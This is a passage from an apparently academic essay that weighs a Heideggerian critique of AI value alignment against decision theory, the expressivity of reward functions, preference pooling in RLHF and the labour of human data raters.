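Step 2 is mostly empirical. The company would collect thousands of pairs of letters and record which letter in each pair people preferred. The step holds only for some rewards, since a thermostat or a program that checks proofs needs no such records. *The Specification Trap* adds that engineers freeze the reward model once they have trained it, which leaves the system disconnected from the judges' values until it is retrained. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the field's literature, finds that alignment research rarely tries to define values. Researchers can evidently collect judgements without deciding what the judgements are about. Calling the stored judgements standing reserve takes interpretation, however, since a census also stores facts about people.

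Step 3 is the main interpretive step, and its second half is ambiguous. "Drops from view" may mean that something has no effect on training, which follows mathematically if the reward contains no term for it and no term that varies with it. If the assistant only ever writes letters, for example, its reward cannot favour visiting someone instead. The phrase may also mean that people stop seeing the thing, and Heidegger's account needs this second meaning. But the engineer who trained the assistant may still know that a visit is sometimes kinder, so inferring the second meaning from the first requires evidence about people.

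*Culture in the Code* (2026), which approaches alignment from anthropology, illustrates how the two can come together. When foresters manage a forest only for timber yield, it can lose its healthy soil, animals and cultural meaning, although nobody chose to discard them. The paper also accepts that optimisation is powerful and usually appropriate in areas such as logistics and route planning. This suggests that harm depends on what people optimise, whereas the five steps of the Heideggerian argument attribute it to the form of optimisation.

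Step 4 is a causal claim that researchers could test. If it holds for the condolence letters, people who read many of them will come to write and expect letters of that kind. *The message hidden within the pattern* (2026) calls this the reverse alignment problem, in which people simplify their values until machines can satisfy them, rather than fitting machines to complicated human values. The mechanism is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people adopt a simplified measure of something they care about and use it in place of the original. Heidegger's newspaper readers, whose opinions the press makes available on demand, are an early example of something similar. But value capture requires only a measure that people adopt, so a school league table could produce it without any AI system.

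Step 5 combines all three kinds of claim. Suppose the company adds a sincerity score to the tact score and maximises their weighted sum. The result is still one number, so step 1 must still hold. Mathematics does not guarantee steps 2, 3 and 4, because the company might write the new rule by hand and collect no further judgements, or its customers might never adjust to the letters. Step 5 is therefore too strong as it stands. A critic who wants to keep it has to show that steps 2, 3 and 4 also hold after each repair, and Shakeri's observation that Bayesian and fairness methods still calculate does not show this.

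The conclusion is also broader than the steps support. They concern values turned into targets to maximise, but people also specify values in statutes, vows and professional codes, most of which do not require anyone to maximise anything. Even if all five steps held, they would count only against optimising a specified value, not against specifying it. Thomson's footnote suggests an argument for the broader conclusion, but that argument would have to rest on Heidegger's objection to the idea of a value.

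### Limitation or redescription

An argument of this kind can be correct in every step and still tell engineers nothing they did not know. They already say that proxies leave things out. Redescription means giving a known problem a new vocabulary without adding a prediction, an explanation or a different course of action. The Heideggerian reading finds a real limitation of value specification if it does at least one of the following:

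- It predicts a failure that better data or better models would not remove.
- It explains together several failures that people otherwise treat as separate.
- It recommends a different action from the one engineers would otherwise take.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because engineers can try to add anything a critic says is missing. Once a critic has pointed out that the condolence assistant never suggests a visit, for example, the company can add visits to the options and ask people to judge those too. The critic therefore needs a general reason why something will always be left out, or why including it would spoil it. Perhaps tact stops being tact when somebody performs it for a score. The prediction would then have to hold even with unlimited comparisons, careful judges and a reward model that reproduced every judgement exactly.

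Shakeri tries to meet the second condition with cases from triage, policing and recommendation, but "the designers chose the wrong objective" already explains all three. A better attempt would show that failures engineers study separately, such as the loss of minority judgements in training and the later narrowing of users' tastes, have a common source.

Shakeri does better on the third condition. The paper proposes that data science teachers include cases on when not to optimise, and that a human stay in charge of irreversible decisions even if an AI system would make them more accurately. An engineer who saw human review as a stopgap until the models improved would disagree with the second proposal. However, people who have never read Heidegger also defend human review, because they think somebody must be accountable.

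Passing the test would therefore not prove that Heidegger was needed. *The Specification Trap* and *The message hidden within the pattern* cover much of steps 1, 2 and 4 with ideas from Berlin and Nguyen. Where the two papers predict the same failures, the limitation may be real even though "enframing" adds nothing to it. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, also come close to Heidegger's worry about crowding out. They argue that an ethics of alignment preoccupied with control weakens people's capacity to make fuller ethical judgements and political decisions about how to live with AI.

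A Heideggerian might refuse the test, because asking what a line of thought is good for is itself calculative. Heidegger did not try to show his audience in Meßkirch that meditative thinking was useful. Someone who claims only that enframing impoverishes how people understand themselves can consistently take this position, but someone who says that specifying values fails cannot, since engineers can reasonably ask what goes wrong and when. Shakeri has already accepted that sort of question by calling the absence of care "genuinely explanatory".

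## Heidegger's objection to the word "value"

The five steps count at most against optimising a value that somebody has specified. To object to specifying values at all, a critic needs a reason to think that something goes wrong as soon as people call what matters to them a value. Shakeri does not give one. The claim that encoding values turns them into resources assumes that nothing was wrong with them until an engineer encoded them, but Heidegger thought the damage was already done when people called them values.

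Heidegger argued for this in two post-war publications. His *Letter on "Humanism"* answered the French philosopher Jean Beaufret, who had written to him in November 1946 asking what role humanism still had. According to Mitchell, the letter was Heidegger's first publication after the war. He treated the subject at greater length in an essay on Friedrich Nietzsche's saying that God is dead. The essay has two English translations, one called *The Word of Nietzsche* and the other in the collection *Off the Beaten Track*.

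### The argument in the Letter

Heidegger's claim in the *Letter* sounds like a contradiction: calling something a value robs it of its worth. It is less odd in German, where "value" is *Wert* but the thing loses its *Würde*, a word that usually means dignity. His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. To value something is to posit it from a point of view, which means setting it up as something that counts.
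2. Whatever people posit in this way counts only for those who posit it.
3. Calling a thing a value, even the highest value, therefore makes its worth depend on people's estimation of it.

The first premise comes from Heidegger's reading of Nietzsche. He describes a value as whatever someone has in view when they aim at something and reckon upon it. For example, a hiker who needs somewhere to sleep sees a flat ledge as valuable. If the hiker goes home, the ledge is still there, but no one values it as a bed anymore. This description of value closely resembles his later account of calculative thinking.

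Treating a ledge this way is uncontroversial, but Heidegger objects that modern people treat art, human dignity and God the same way. A theologian who calls God the highest value means to praise God, but puts God at the top of a scale that people made. Such praise can be an insult, as when someone tells an old friend that he ranks first among their contacts. This is why Heidegger writes in the *Letter*, as quoted by Wearing (2024) in *Thinking Against Humanism?*, that "thinking in values is the greatest blasphemy imaginable against Being".

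Heidegger thought that people began talking about "values" only in the nineteenth century, and he remarked that the concept had become as vague as it was popular. Wearing cites the earlier *Introduction to Metaphysics*, where Heidegger says that in the modern age values provide the measure for every domain of beings.

Heidegger says in the *Letter* that thinking against values is not the same as declaring things worthless, and that he opposes humanism because it "does not set the *humanitas* of the human being high enough". In *Pathmarks*, the volume that contains the *Letter*, he writes that people do not decide whether and how things appear to them, but that they have the task of guarding the openness in which things can appear as what they are. He also wanted rules to live by, but thought they had to come from being itself, since otherwise law would only be something that human reason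 had made up. He does not explain how anyone would recognise such a rule, and Wearing argues that he gives up moral resources that people need.

### Values and the will to power

The Nietzsche essay connects values with what Heidegger later said about technology. The link is the will to power, Nietzsche's name for a striving to grow in strength and command. Heidegger reads Nietzsche as finding this striving in everything that exists.

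In a note of 1887–88, Nietzsche defined value in terms of the conditions under which living things preserve and enhance themselves. Heidegger reads preservation and enhancement as belonging together, because a life that only preserves itself is already in decline. Life has to hold on to what it has and use that as a base for growth. The will to power therefore sets itself two kinds of condition. It needs things it can rely on, which Nietzsche associates with truth, and things that open up new possibilities, which he associates with art. In the *Off the Beaten Track* translation, value is "a condition set in the will to power for the will to power".

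If values serve growth, they come with a more and a less. Heidegger says that value "stands in intimate relation to a so-much, to quantity and number". On this account people do not first have values and then make the mistake of measuring them, because values already have a scale of increase and decrease built into them. (Whether a single scale could hold everything people value is a further question.)

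Growth also needs a secure base. In the same essay, Heidegger describes the will as securing beings in their *Bestand*, which the translator renders as "duration", and sums up the age in the sentence "Being has become value". He later used *Bestand* to mean standing reserve. Here it means permanence at least as much as stock, so the essay anticipates the later concept without stating it. Still, the essay gives the Heideggerian critic a reason, missing from the five steps, to think that whatever people regard as a value is already becoming a supply.

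Nietzsche thought that Europe's highest values were losing their hold, which he called nihilism, and he hoped that people would create new ones. Detmer (1989), in *Heidegger and Nietzsche on "thinking in values"*, explains Heidegger's view that creating new values completes nihilism rather than curing it, because it makes positing values into a principle. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that replaced a poor list of values with a much better one would not address Heidegger's objection.

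### A friendship, listed and then scored

Applied to the phrase "value alignment", the argument could be an objection to the word "value", to the idea that values are items a person holds, or to the idea that a system should maximise them. These three objections are easy to confuse.

Suppose Maria drives two hours each way, once a month, to see Tom, an old school friend. She tries an AI assistant that plans weekends, and it starts by asking for her values. She types "friendship" and, when asked, rates its importance eight out of ten. The assistant scores each possible weekend by the hours she would spend with people she has marked as friends. It soon recommends that she give up the drive, because in those four hours she could see two people who live nearby.

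The word itself is the least promising target for Heidegger's objection. When Maria types "friendship" under "values", she probably means only that her friends matter to her. She would have typed the same thing if the form had asked "What matters to you?", and the assistant would have given the same advice. Gabriel observes that alignment researchers can use "value" as a placeholder for many different things, including desires and intentions. If Heidegger objected only to the word, engineers could answer him by choosing another.

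Tom mattered to Maria, but she listed friendship, which is something in her own life that other people could also supply. This is the closest the example comes to what Heidegger feared, because her estimation has replaced the person she esteemed. But the list does no harm by itself. Maria could fill in the form, forget about it, and drive to see Tom as before. The harm comes when a person or system acts on the list instead of on what it summarizes.

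Maximising the score produces the bad advice. *Culture in the Code*, the anthropological paper that used the forest example, argues that people cannot replace a treasured friend with someone who serves an equivalent social function, because the two friends differ in kind, not in amount. It also objects that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas many values have what Aristotle called a proper measure. Courage, for example, does not mean taking as many risks as possible.

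The objection about "more" is not quite right, because a system can maximise its reward without maximising the thing that earns it. The thermostat's reward stops rising once the room is near 70°F, and Maria's developers could write a reward that peaks at one visit a month and falls on either side. The paper's claim that the right amount depends on the person and the occasion is stronger. If Tom's father died, one visit a month would be too few, and nobody would have known in advance where to put the peak.

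### What alignment papers assume

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* offers some evidence of how common these ideas are in alignment research. It reviews 94 papers in which values are a central concern. To find them, six researchers started with four widely cited papers on alignment, including the 2017 experiments with human comparisons and the InstructGPT paper, then collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and sorted these by number of citations. At least two of the researchers read each of the 94 papers and answered a set of questions about it.

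The study found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, which fits Heidegger's remark that the term is as vague as it is popular. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 87% used utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever gives the highest expected score on a person's or system's preferences. The study also found that 91% did not specify which group of people's values they were discussing.

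Pairs of readers agreed about utility maximisation 84% of the time, but only 51% of the time about whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treated them as fixed is weak. RLHF maximises a score by construction, so a sample that started from the founding papers on RLHF was bound to contain a lot of maximisation, and the study itself calls the result unsurprising. The sample also stops in 2024. Finally, a researcher can maximise a score for practical reasons without believing that values are quantities.

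McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) instead define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition no longer treats values as a fixed list to be copied into a machine. But the process still aims to "express and implement abstract values", so Heidegger's argument, if it is sound, applies here too.

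### Does valuing create worth?

The argument's soundness depends mainly on its second premise, which a value realist would reject. Value realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, Maria values Tom because she has come to see that he is loyal and patient, and he was both before she met him. They can accept that she sees this from her own point of view. Someone reading a thermometer also has to stand somewhere, but the temperature of the room doesn't depend on where they stand. So the fact that people always value things from a point of view doesn't show that worth exists only for a point of view.

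The history of the word also counts against Heidegger. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price from those that have dignity, and he explained dignity as an inner *Wert* ("value"). He was using the word for exactly the kind of worth that Heidegger says it destroys.

Heidegger knew that people would defend the objectivity of values, and he replied in the *Letter* that those who try to prove it do not know what they are doing. He seems to have meant that they still picture worth as a feature of an object that a human judge inspects and certifies. That may explain his distaste for the idea, but it does not show that the worth depends on the judge.

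Heidegger's earlier philosophy brings him closer to the realist than the *Letter* suggests. Pippin (2023), in *The Metaphysical Nietzsche?*, points out that Heidegger always denied that people first meet a bare object and then project significance onto it. He thought things already matter to people when they encounter them. If Pippin is right, Heidegger and the realist agree that Maria did not make Tom matter by deciding that he should. They disagree about whether the word "value" implies that she did. Ordinary usage favours the realist here, since people often speak of discovering the value of something they had overlooked.

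Pippin also argues that Heidegger misread Nietzsche. Heidegger's lectures on Nietzsche run to 1,150 pages in the original edition and hardly mention the books Nietzsche published, relying instead on his notebooks. In the notes, Nietzsche often doesn't make clear whether he is stating his own view or describing somebody else's. Pippin suggests that what Nietzsche called value may be close to what Heidegger himself called significance, the way things matter to people before they reflect. He cites Nietzsche's remark that the highest values devalue themselves. The remark is hard to understand if people impose values by an act of will, because they could presumably impose them again. It makes more sense if the values have stopped mattering to people.

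Pippin presents this as a suggestion, and even if he is right, Heidegger might still have described correctly how other modern people talk about values. But it would do more damage to the link between values and technology, because the step from values to a will that secures its supplies rests on Heidegger's reading of Nietzsche's definition. Without that reading, a critic would need separate evidence that people who speak of values treat them as conditions of growth.

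Alignment researchers can reply differently. Gabriel describes values as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and notes that philosophers dispute whether such facts exist. He doesn't think designers need to settle this, because in practice they would align AI with a set of beliefs about value, "not with value itself". On this view, the assistant's score records something about Maria's opinions without affecting Tom's worth.

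The distinction answers the charge that specifying values makes worth depend on human estimation. But what Heidegger says about values in general is true of preference data, because a preference record contains only someone's estimation. An engineer who remembers this has not made the mistake Heidegger objects to. The system, however, trains only on the estimation and can't check Maria's rating against Tom's worth.

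Gabriel also gives a reason to align AI with shared moral beliefs even if there are no objective values, which is that such beliefs help communities stabilise their relationships and flourish over time. This is very close to Nietzsche's conditions of preservation and enhancement. Gabriel offers it as a fallback, alongside the possibility that people's beliefs track something real, and he does not reduce values to this function. Still, a Heideggerian could fairly cite it as an example of explaining values by what they do for those who hold them.

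### Critics who keep the word

Several critics of value alignment reach similar practical conclusions through different arguments. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* traces the field's assumptions to economics, particularly the theory that a person's choices reveal stable preferences. It recommends that researchers treat values as constructed in particular social and cultural settings, instead of as abstract, universal things people possess. It draws on the anthropologist David Graeber, who suggested that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form their society recognises.

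*Culture in the Code* holds that values emerge through social practice. One of its examples is the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's account of gift exchange. People who receive a gift ought to reciprocate, but only after some time, because doing so at once would turn the gift into a purchase. A system that had learned only that people like to be repaid would repay immediately and spoil the exchange. The online essay *Beyond Alignment* criticizes the field from nearly the opposite position, arguing that values are features of reality and that the field treats them as preferences to add up.

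These critics disagree about what values are, but without relying on Heidegger, any of them could tell Maria's developers to stop treating hours with friends as something to increase. Heidegger's argument, unlike theirs, would also apply to the critics. He would presumably have thought that a value people construct is even more obviously a product of their estimation. He was also suspicious of appeals to culture. In a passage that appears in *Martin Heidegger and the Question of Literature*, he says it is a mark of the modern age that people understand what they do as culture, and culture as "the realization of the highest values". This does little to weaken the anthropologists' position, because by culture they mean a shared way of life in which things already have meaning. That is close to what Heidegger called a world.

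The part of Heidegger's objection that survives is that Tom dropped out of the description when Maria typed "friendship". This happened before anyone assigned a number, so removing the numbers would not reverse it. An assistant with no scores, only a sentence saying that Maria values friendship, could still suggest that she see the people who live nearby. Its developers could make that less likely by having it record that she goes to see Tom, and why, as an anthropologist would probably have advised from the start.

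## Can one number represent what people value?

Maria's assistant overlooked Tom before it scored anything, and it then also put every possible weekend on a single scale. Step 1 of the five-step argument is that training on a reward always requires such a scale. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have worked out in some detail what a single scale can represent, mostly without drawing on Heidegger.

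### What a utility number records

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They built on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns someone choosing among outcomes and gambles, and it has four axioms:

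1. Completeness: for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if the person prefers an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
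4. Continuity: if B falls between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the person likes exactly as much as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the option with the higher average number.

Suppose Maria would rather visit Tom than see a film, and rather see a film than stay in. She is indifferent between the film and a gamble with a 60% chance of the visit and a 40% chance of staying in. If we assign 1 to the visit and 0 to staying in, we have to assign 0.6 to the film. We could represent her preferences equally well with 50 for the visit, 10 for staying in and 34 for the film, just as we can measure the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

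The utility number therefore records her choices, not an amount of something, such as pleasure, that she gets from the visit. Someone who wants exactly one visit a month also has a utility function if their preferences fit the axioms. So the theorem does not support the idea, which Heidegger found in Nietzsche, that whatever people value must itself come in larger and smaller amounts.

The theorem starts with choices and derives numbers that summarise them. RLHF then uses the numbers to produce new behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as reversing the theorem, because researchers then treat utility as the source of preferences. The Heideggerian complaint is stronger against a number used as a target than against one that only records choices.

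### Adding up rewards

A utility function can score a whole history at once, but the usual kind of reward function, called Markov, scores each step using only the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no reward function of this kind can express certain tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. A smaller example has two situations and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each situation.

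A meal planner illustrates the difficulty. It should serve fish at either lunch or dinner, and meat at the other meal. Its only input is which meal comes next. Suppose the reward at lunch is 3 for fish and 1 for meat. For the two acceptable days to tie, fish must also earn 2 more than meat at dinner, say 4 to meat's 2. Both acceptable days then total 5, but a day with fish twice totals 7. If meat earns more than fish by the same amount at both meals, a day with meat twice scores highest. If fish and meat earn the same at each meal, all four possible days tie.

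Bowling and colleagues identified a fifth axiom that such tasks violate. Under this axiom, putting the same experience before two histories must multiply the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that experience. The meal planner's task violates it because fish at lunch reverses which dinner is better. They proved that the reward hypothesis, as they interpret its terms, holds exactly when a goal satisfies all five axioms.

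This limit is easy to get around if the planner can remember earlier events. A chatbot's reward model usually reads the whole prompt and answer, so it already has much of the memory required. The result is therefore weak evidence that values cannot be measured.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, which is harder to dismiss, involves two ways of behaving that differ only in a situation that never comes up. Bowling and colleagues exclude by assumption any preference between the two, since they produce identical outcomes. But people do care about such differences. A friend who would give away a secret if asked is a worse friend than one who would not, even if nobody ever asks. A score for what actually happens would be the same for both friends. Engineers can test what a system would do in simulated situations, but only in those they have thought of.

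Limits also cause trouble. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest route that averages no more than one near miss per thousand trips:

| Route | Minutes | Near misses per thousand trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1.0 |
| B | 20 | 1.8 |
| C | 40 | 0 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip sends half the taxis along C. Mixing A with C averages 35 minutes and 0.5 near misses, while mixing B with C averages 30 minutes and 0.9. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the faster one, which includes B. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity. Engineers can still train a system under a limit, so this counts against the reward hypothesis more than against engineering.

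### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for the Heideggerian argument. Bowling and colleagues note that being indifferent between an apple and a banana differs from having no preference at all. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have defended this distinction with what is now called the small-improvement argument.

Suppose Maria has to choose between a nursing job in her home town and a place in an orchestra abroad. After much thought, she doesn't judge either to be better. The orchestra then offers her £500 a year more. If the jobs had been equal, the raise would have made the orchestra the better choice. Maria prefers the orchestra job with the raise to the same job without it, but she still doesn't judge it better than nursing. So the two original jobs were not equal, even though neither was better.

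A person may think that neither nursing nor playing in an orchestra is the better job, and still think so after the orchestra job comes with a raise. No set of numbers can represent these judgments. If the two jobs had the same number, the raise would lift the orchestra above nursing. The argument therefore denies completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Raz concluded that options are incommensurable when neither is true. Chang thinks people can still compare such options, but in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, that she calls being "on a par".

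A sceptic can reply that one job is better and Maria doesn't know which. This is plausible for careers, since much depends on how they turn out. It is less plausible when everything relevant is in front of her, as when she compares two letters of condolence. There is also some experimental evidence. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study with two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the same study as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

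Training on comparisons can hide these gaps. Suppose judges compare a gentle letter, a frank letter, and the same frank letter with a spelling mistake corrected. Ninety per cent prefer the corrected version to the uncorrected one. Each frank version wins half its comparisons with the gentle letter, because judges can't rank the two but have to pick one. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that 64% of people prefer the corrected frank letter to the gentle one. The judges did not express that preference, and collecting more of the same comparisons would not correct the error.

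Some alignment researchers think rationality requires completeness, because a person with incomplete preferences can seemingly be led into a loss. Maria might swap the orchestra job with the raise for nursing, and then swap nursing for the orchestra job without the raise. Neither swap seems wrong, but she ends up £500 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on recent work in decision theory, argue that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If they are right, a system could leave some options unranked without becoming easy to exploit.

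### Reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. They call "preference" a thin concept because it records only that one option is better than another. Thick concepts such as honesty and kindness both describe and evaluate. Two judges might both choose the gentle letter, one because it is kind and the other because it is short. Their recorded preferences would be identical, but they might well disagree about the next pair.

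One proposal models human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept, weighs the results against each other where the context provides a way to do so, and then decides. Some pairs may remain unranked, which can be represented by giving each option a range instead of a single number. If an orchestra job has a range of 4–8 and nursing has a range of 5–7, a raise that shifts the orchestra job's range to 4.1–8.1 still leaves the two jobs unranked.

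Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score may be good enough for some choices, such as grocery shopping, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. They also point out that judges in RLHF are often assessing how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, as a teacher marks an essay, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. They conclude that designers should align a system with standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help Maria think about the two jobs without deciding for her which is better.

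### What happens when preferences are pooled

Reward models usually learn from many people, and those people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning from such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

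Suppose 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The average points per person are:

| Answer | From the 55% | From the 45% | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 × 2 | 0.45 × 0 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.55 × 1 | 0.45 × 2 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.55 × 0 | 0.45 × 1 | 0.45 |

B wins, although 55% of people prefer A to B. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores would predict that only about 37% do.

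Everyone ranks C immediately below B, so C could be a clumsier wording of B. If the engineers had never included C, A would have won by 55% to 45%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this weakness is especially problematic for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Researchers can correct for it by giving less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

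These results partly support Shakeri's claim that RLHF gives a model the average voice of the public. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics of the method have long complained that it rewards blandness, which is close to what Heidegger called levelling.

But B is neither an average of anyone's opinions nor the majority's choice. The result also depends on how engineers process the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. This leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. A beats both B and C, so A wins. The same opinions can therefore produce a different winner because an engineer changed one step. Shakeri's comparison with *das Man* overlooks this,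 because it attributes to the public a result that partly comes from a choice of voting rule.

Pooled comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but the others may lose their chance to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, asking each judge for two comparisons instead of one gives enough information to account for how strongly people feel.

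### Alternatives to a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer, so that disagreement remains visible. They tested this on data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving such answers. One version of the new method did so for 32% when they ranked answers by average score, but for only 13% when they ranked them by a score near the bottom of each distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The reduction in harmful choices depended on a decision to be cautious where judges disagreed, as well as on recording the disagreement.

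Other researchers work on pluralistic alignment, designing systems to reflect different values instead of one average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats disagreement as part of what the system should learn, and discusses reward functions for individual people or groups. *MixDPO* (2026) models differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. For the condolence letters, a pluralistic assistant might show the user both a frank and a gentle letter, let the user choose a style, or produce each style as often as the public would choose it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) supports the criticism of single averages but argues that some standards should be non-negotiable, even though this would rule out many preferences people have.

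Nash learning from human feedback goes further by not scoring individual answers. It is designed for cases where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. This can happen even when each person's own ranking is consistent, and no single ranking can represent it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method trains a system to do as well as possible when its answers are compared with those of its strongest rival. If the three majorities are the same size, the system gives each answer a third of the time.

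Step 1 is therefore true of rewards but not of all training on human preferences. Nash learning still maximises a number, the system's chance of being preferred to its strongest rival, but the answers themselves don't need to be placed on one scale.

### What the Heideggerian reading adds

A single score cannot represent options that nobody can rank, even with better data. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion without Heidegger, arguing that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability. This counts as a real limitation under the first of the three conditions set out earlier. But Shakeri only asserts that values are incommensurable, while Raz and Chang argue for it.

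Ranges, distributions and constraints are still forms of calculation, as Shakeri says of other refinements, but they don't all have the same effect. An assistant that represents Maria's two jobs as overlapping ranges has no ranking to act on, so its designers can have it leave the decision to her. That gives her room to treat what she values as something other than a quantity to increase, which was the test drawn from comparing Heidegger's work service with a census. A critic who thinks this assistant is just as enframed as one that picks the higher score would have to explain why the difference doesn't matter.

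Heidegger may be more useful for explaining why designers use single scores so often. The mathematician Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, yet most of the alignment papers in the review discussed earlier relied on utility maximisation. A habit of seeing everything as something to order would help explain this. Convenience would help explain it too, because a single number gives a training algorithm a clear direction in which to adjust a model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is still unclear how to build incomplete preferences into systems at scale. If building them in becomes easy and designers still insist on ranking everything, convenience will be a less convincing explanation.

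## Human preference data as a resource

Engineers who give up single scores still need people to say which answers are better. Step 2 of the five-step argument is that engineers gather these judgements and store them for further use. On the Heideggerian reading, the judgements then become standing reserve. Like coal, they can be unlocked, transformed, stored, distributed and switched about.

### From a rater to a reward model

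Suppose Helen rates AI answers for a company that sells training data to AI developers. One request is for a letter to a colleague whose father has died, and she has to choose between two answers. One letter is gentle, and the other mentions how hard the father's last months were. Helen thinks the frank letter would be kinder if the writer had known the father, but she can't tell from the request. She hesitates, then chooses the gentle one.

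| Operation | What happens | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | The vendor asks Helen which letter is better | Her reaction to these two letters | Who is writing, and to whom |
| Transforming | She clicks, which turns her reaction into a label | Which letter she chose | Her reason and her hesitation |
| Storing | The vendor saves the label with the request and both letters | A record that engineers can reuse | Her chance to change her mind |
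| Distributing | The vendor sells the record to a developer | The label | Who Helen is, and any way to ask what she meant |
| Switching about | Engineers train a reward model on it, and perhaps a later one | Some influence on the scores of letters she never saw | The connection with the question she was answering |

Collecting preferences as data first removes their context. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticises RLHF for asking raters to judge harm from isolated examples, when many harms depend on where and how people use a system. It quotes an influential 2022 paper whose researchers chose not to define "helpful" or "harmless" and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Even with that freedom, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue, raters have an incentive to give the answers they think their mostly Western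 employers want. If so, Helen's label may reflect her guess about what the vendor wants instead of her reaction to the letters.

A rater's click doesn't record her reason or her hesitation. The vendor could also ask for a comment, but the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for one. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, reports that some raters were frustrated that they could not give nuanced feedback that might improve the system. One said the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective".

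The label does not change once the vendor has stored it. If Helen's own father died next month and she came to think the frank letter kinder, engineers would still be training on her earlier choice. They probably would not know whose choice it was. The union study describes one vendor, GlobalLogic, that hires some of its raters through at least seven subcontractors.

The five operations fit Helen's judgement better than they fit the Rhine power plant, but they also fit a blood bank, which draws blood, separates it, stores it, sends it to hospitals and redirects it when one runs short. A blood bank can treat blood as a stock without treating donors as one. So the Heideggerian reading needs evidence about how the people who use raters' judgements see the raters, as well as about what happens to the labels.

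### Raters on call

The business is large and growing. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors valued the data company Mercor at $20 billion in November, twice its valuation of October 2025. Mercor draws on a network of more than five million experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on a company financial document, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and about two-thirds went to contractors, who write tasks and test models as well as compare answers.

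Pay varies enormously. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for civil rights lawyers. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, platforms advertised from $24 to $300 an hour to US residents on 4 December 2026 for expert work in law, medicine and finance. The 160 American data workers in the union study reported a median of $15. Workers in Kenya took home as little as $1.32 an hour for some of the earlier work behind ChatGPT, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They read descriptions of murder and child abuse so that the system could learn to filter them out.

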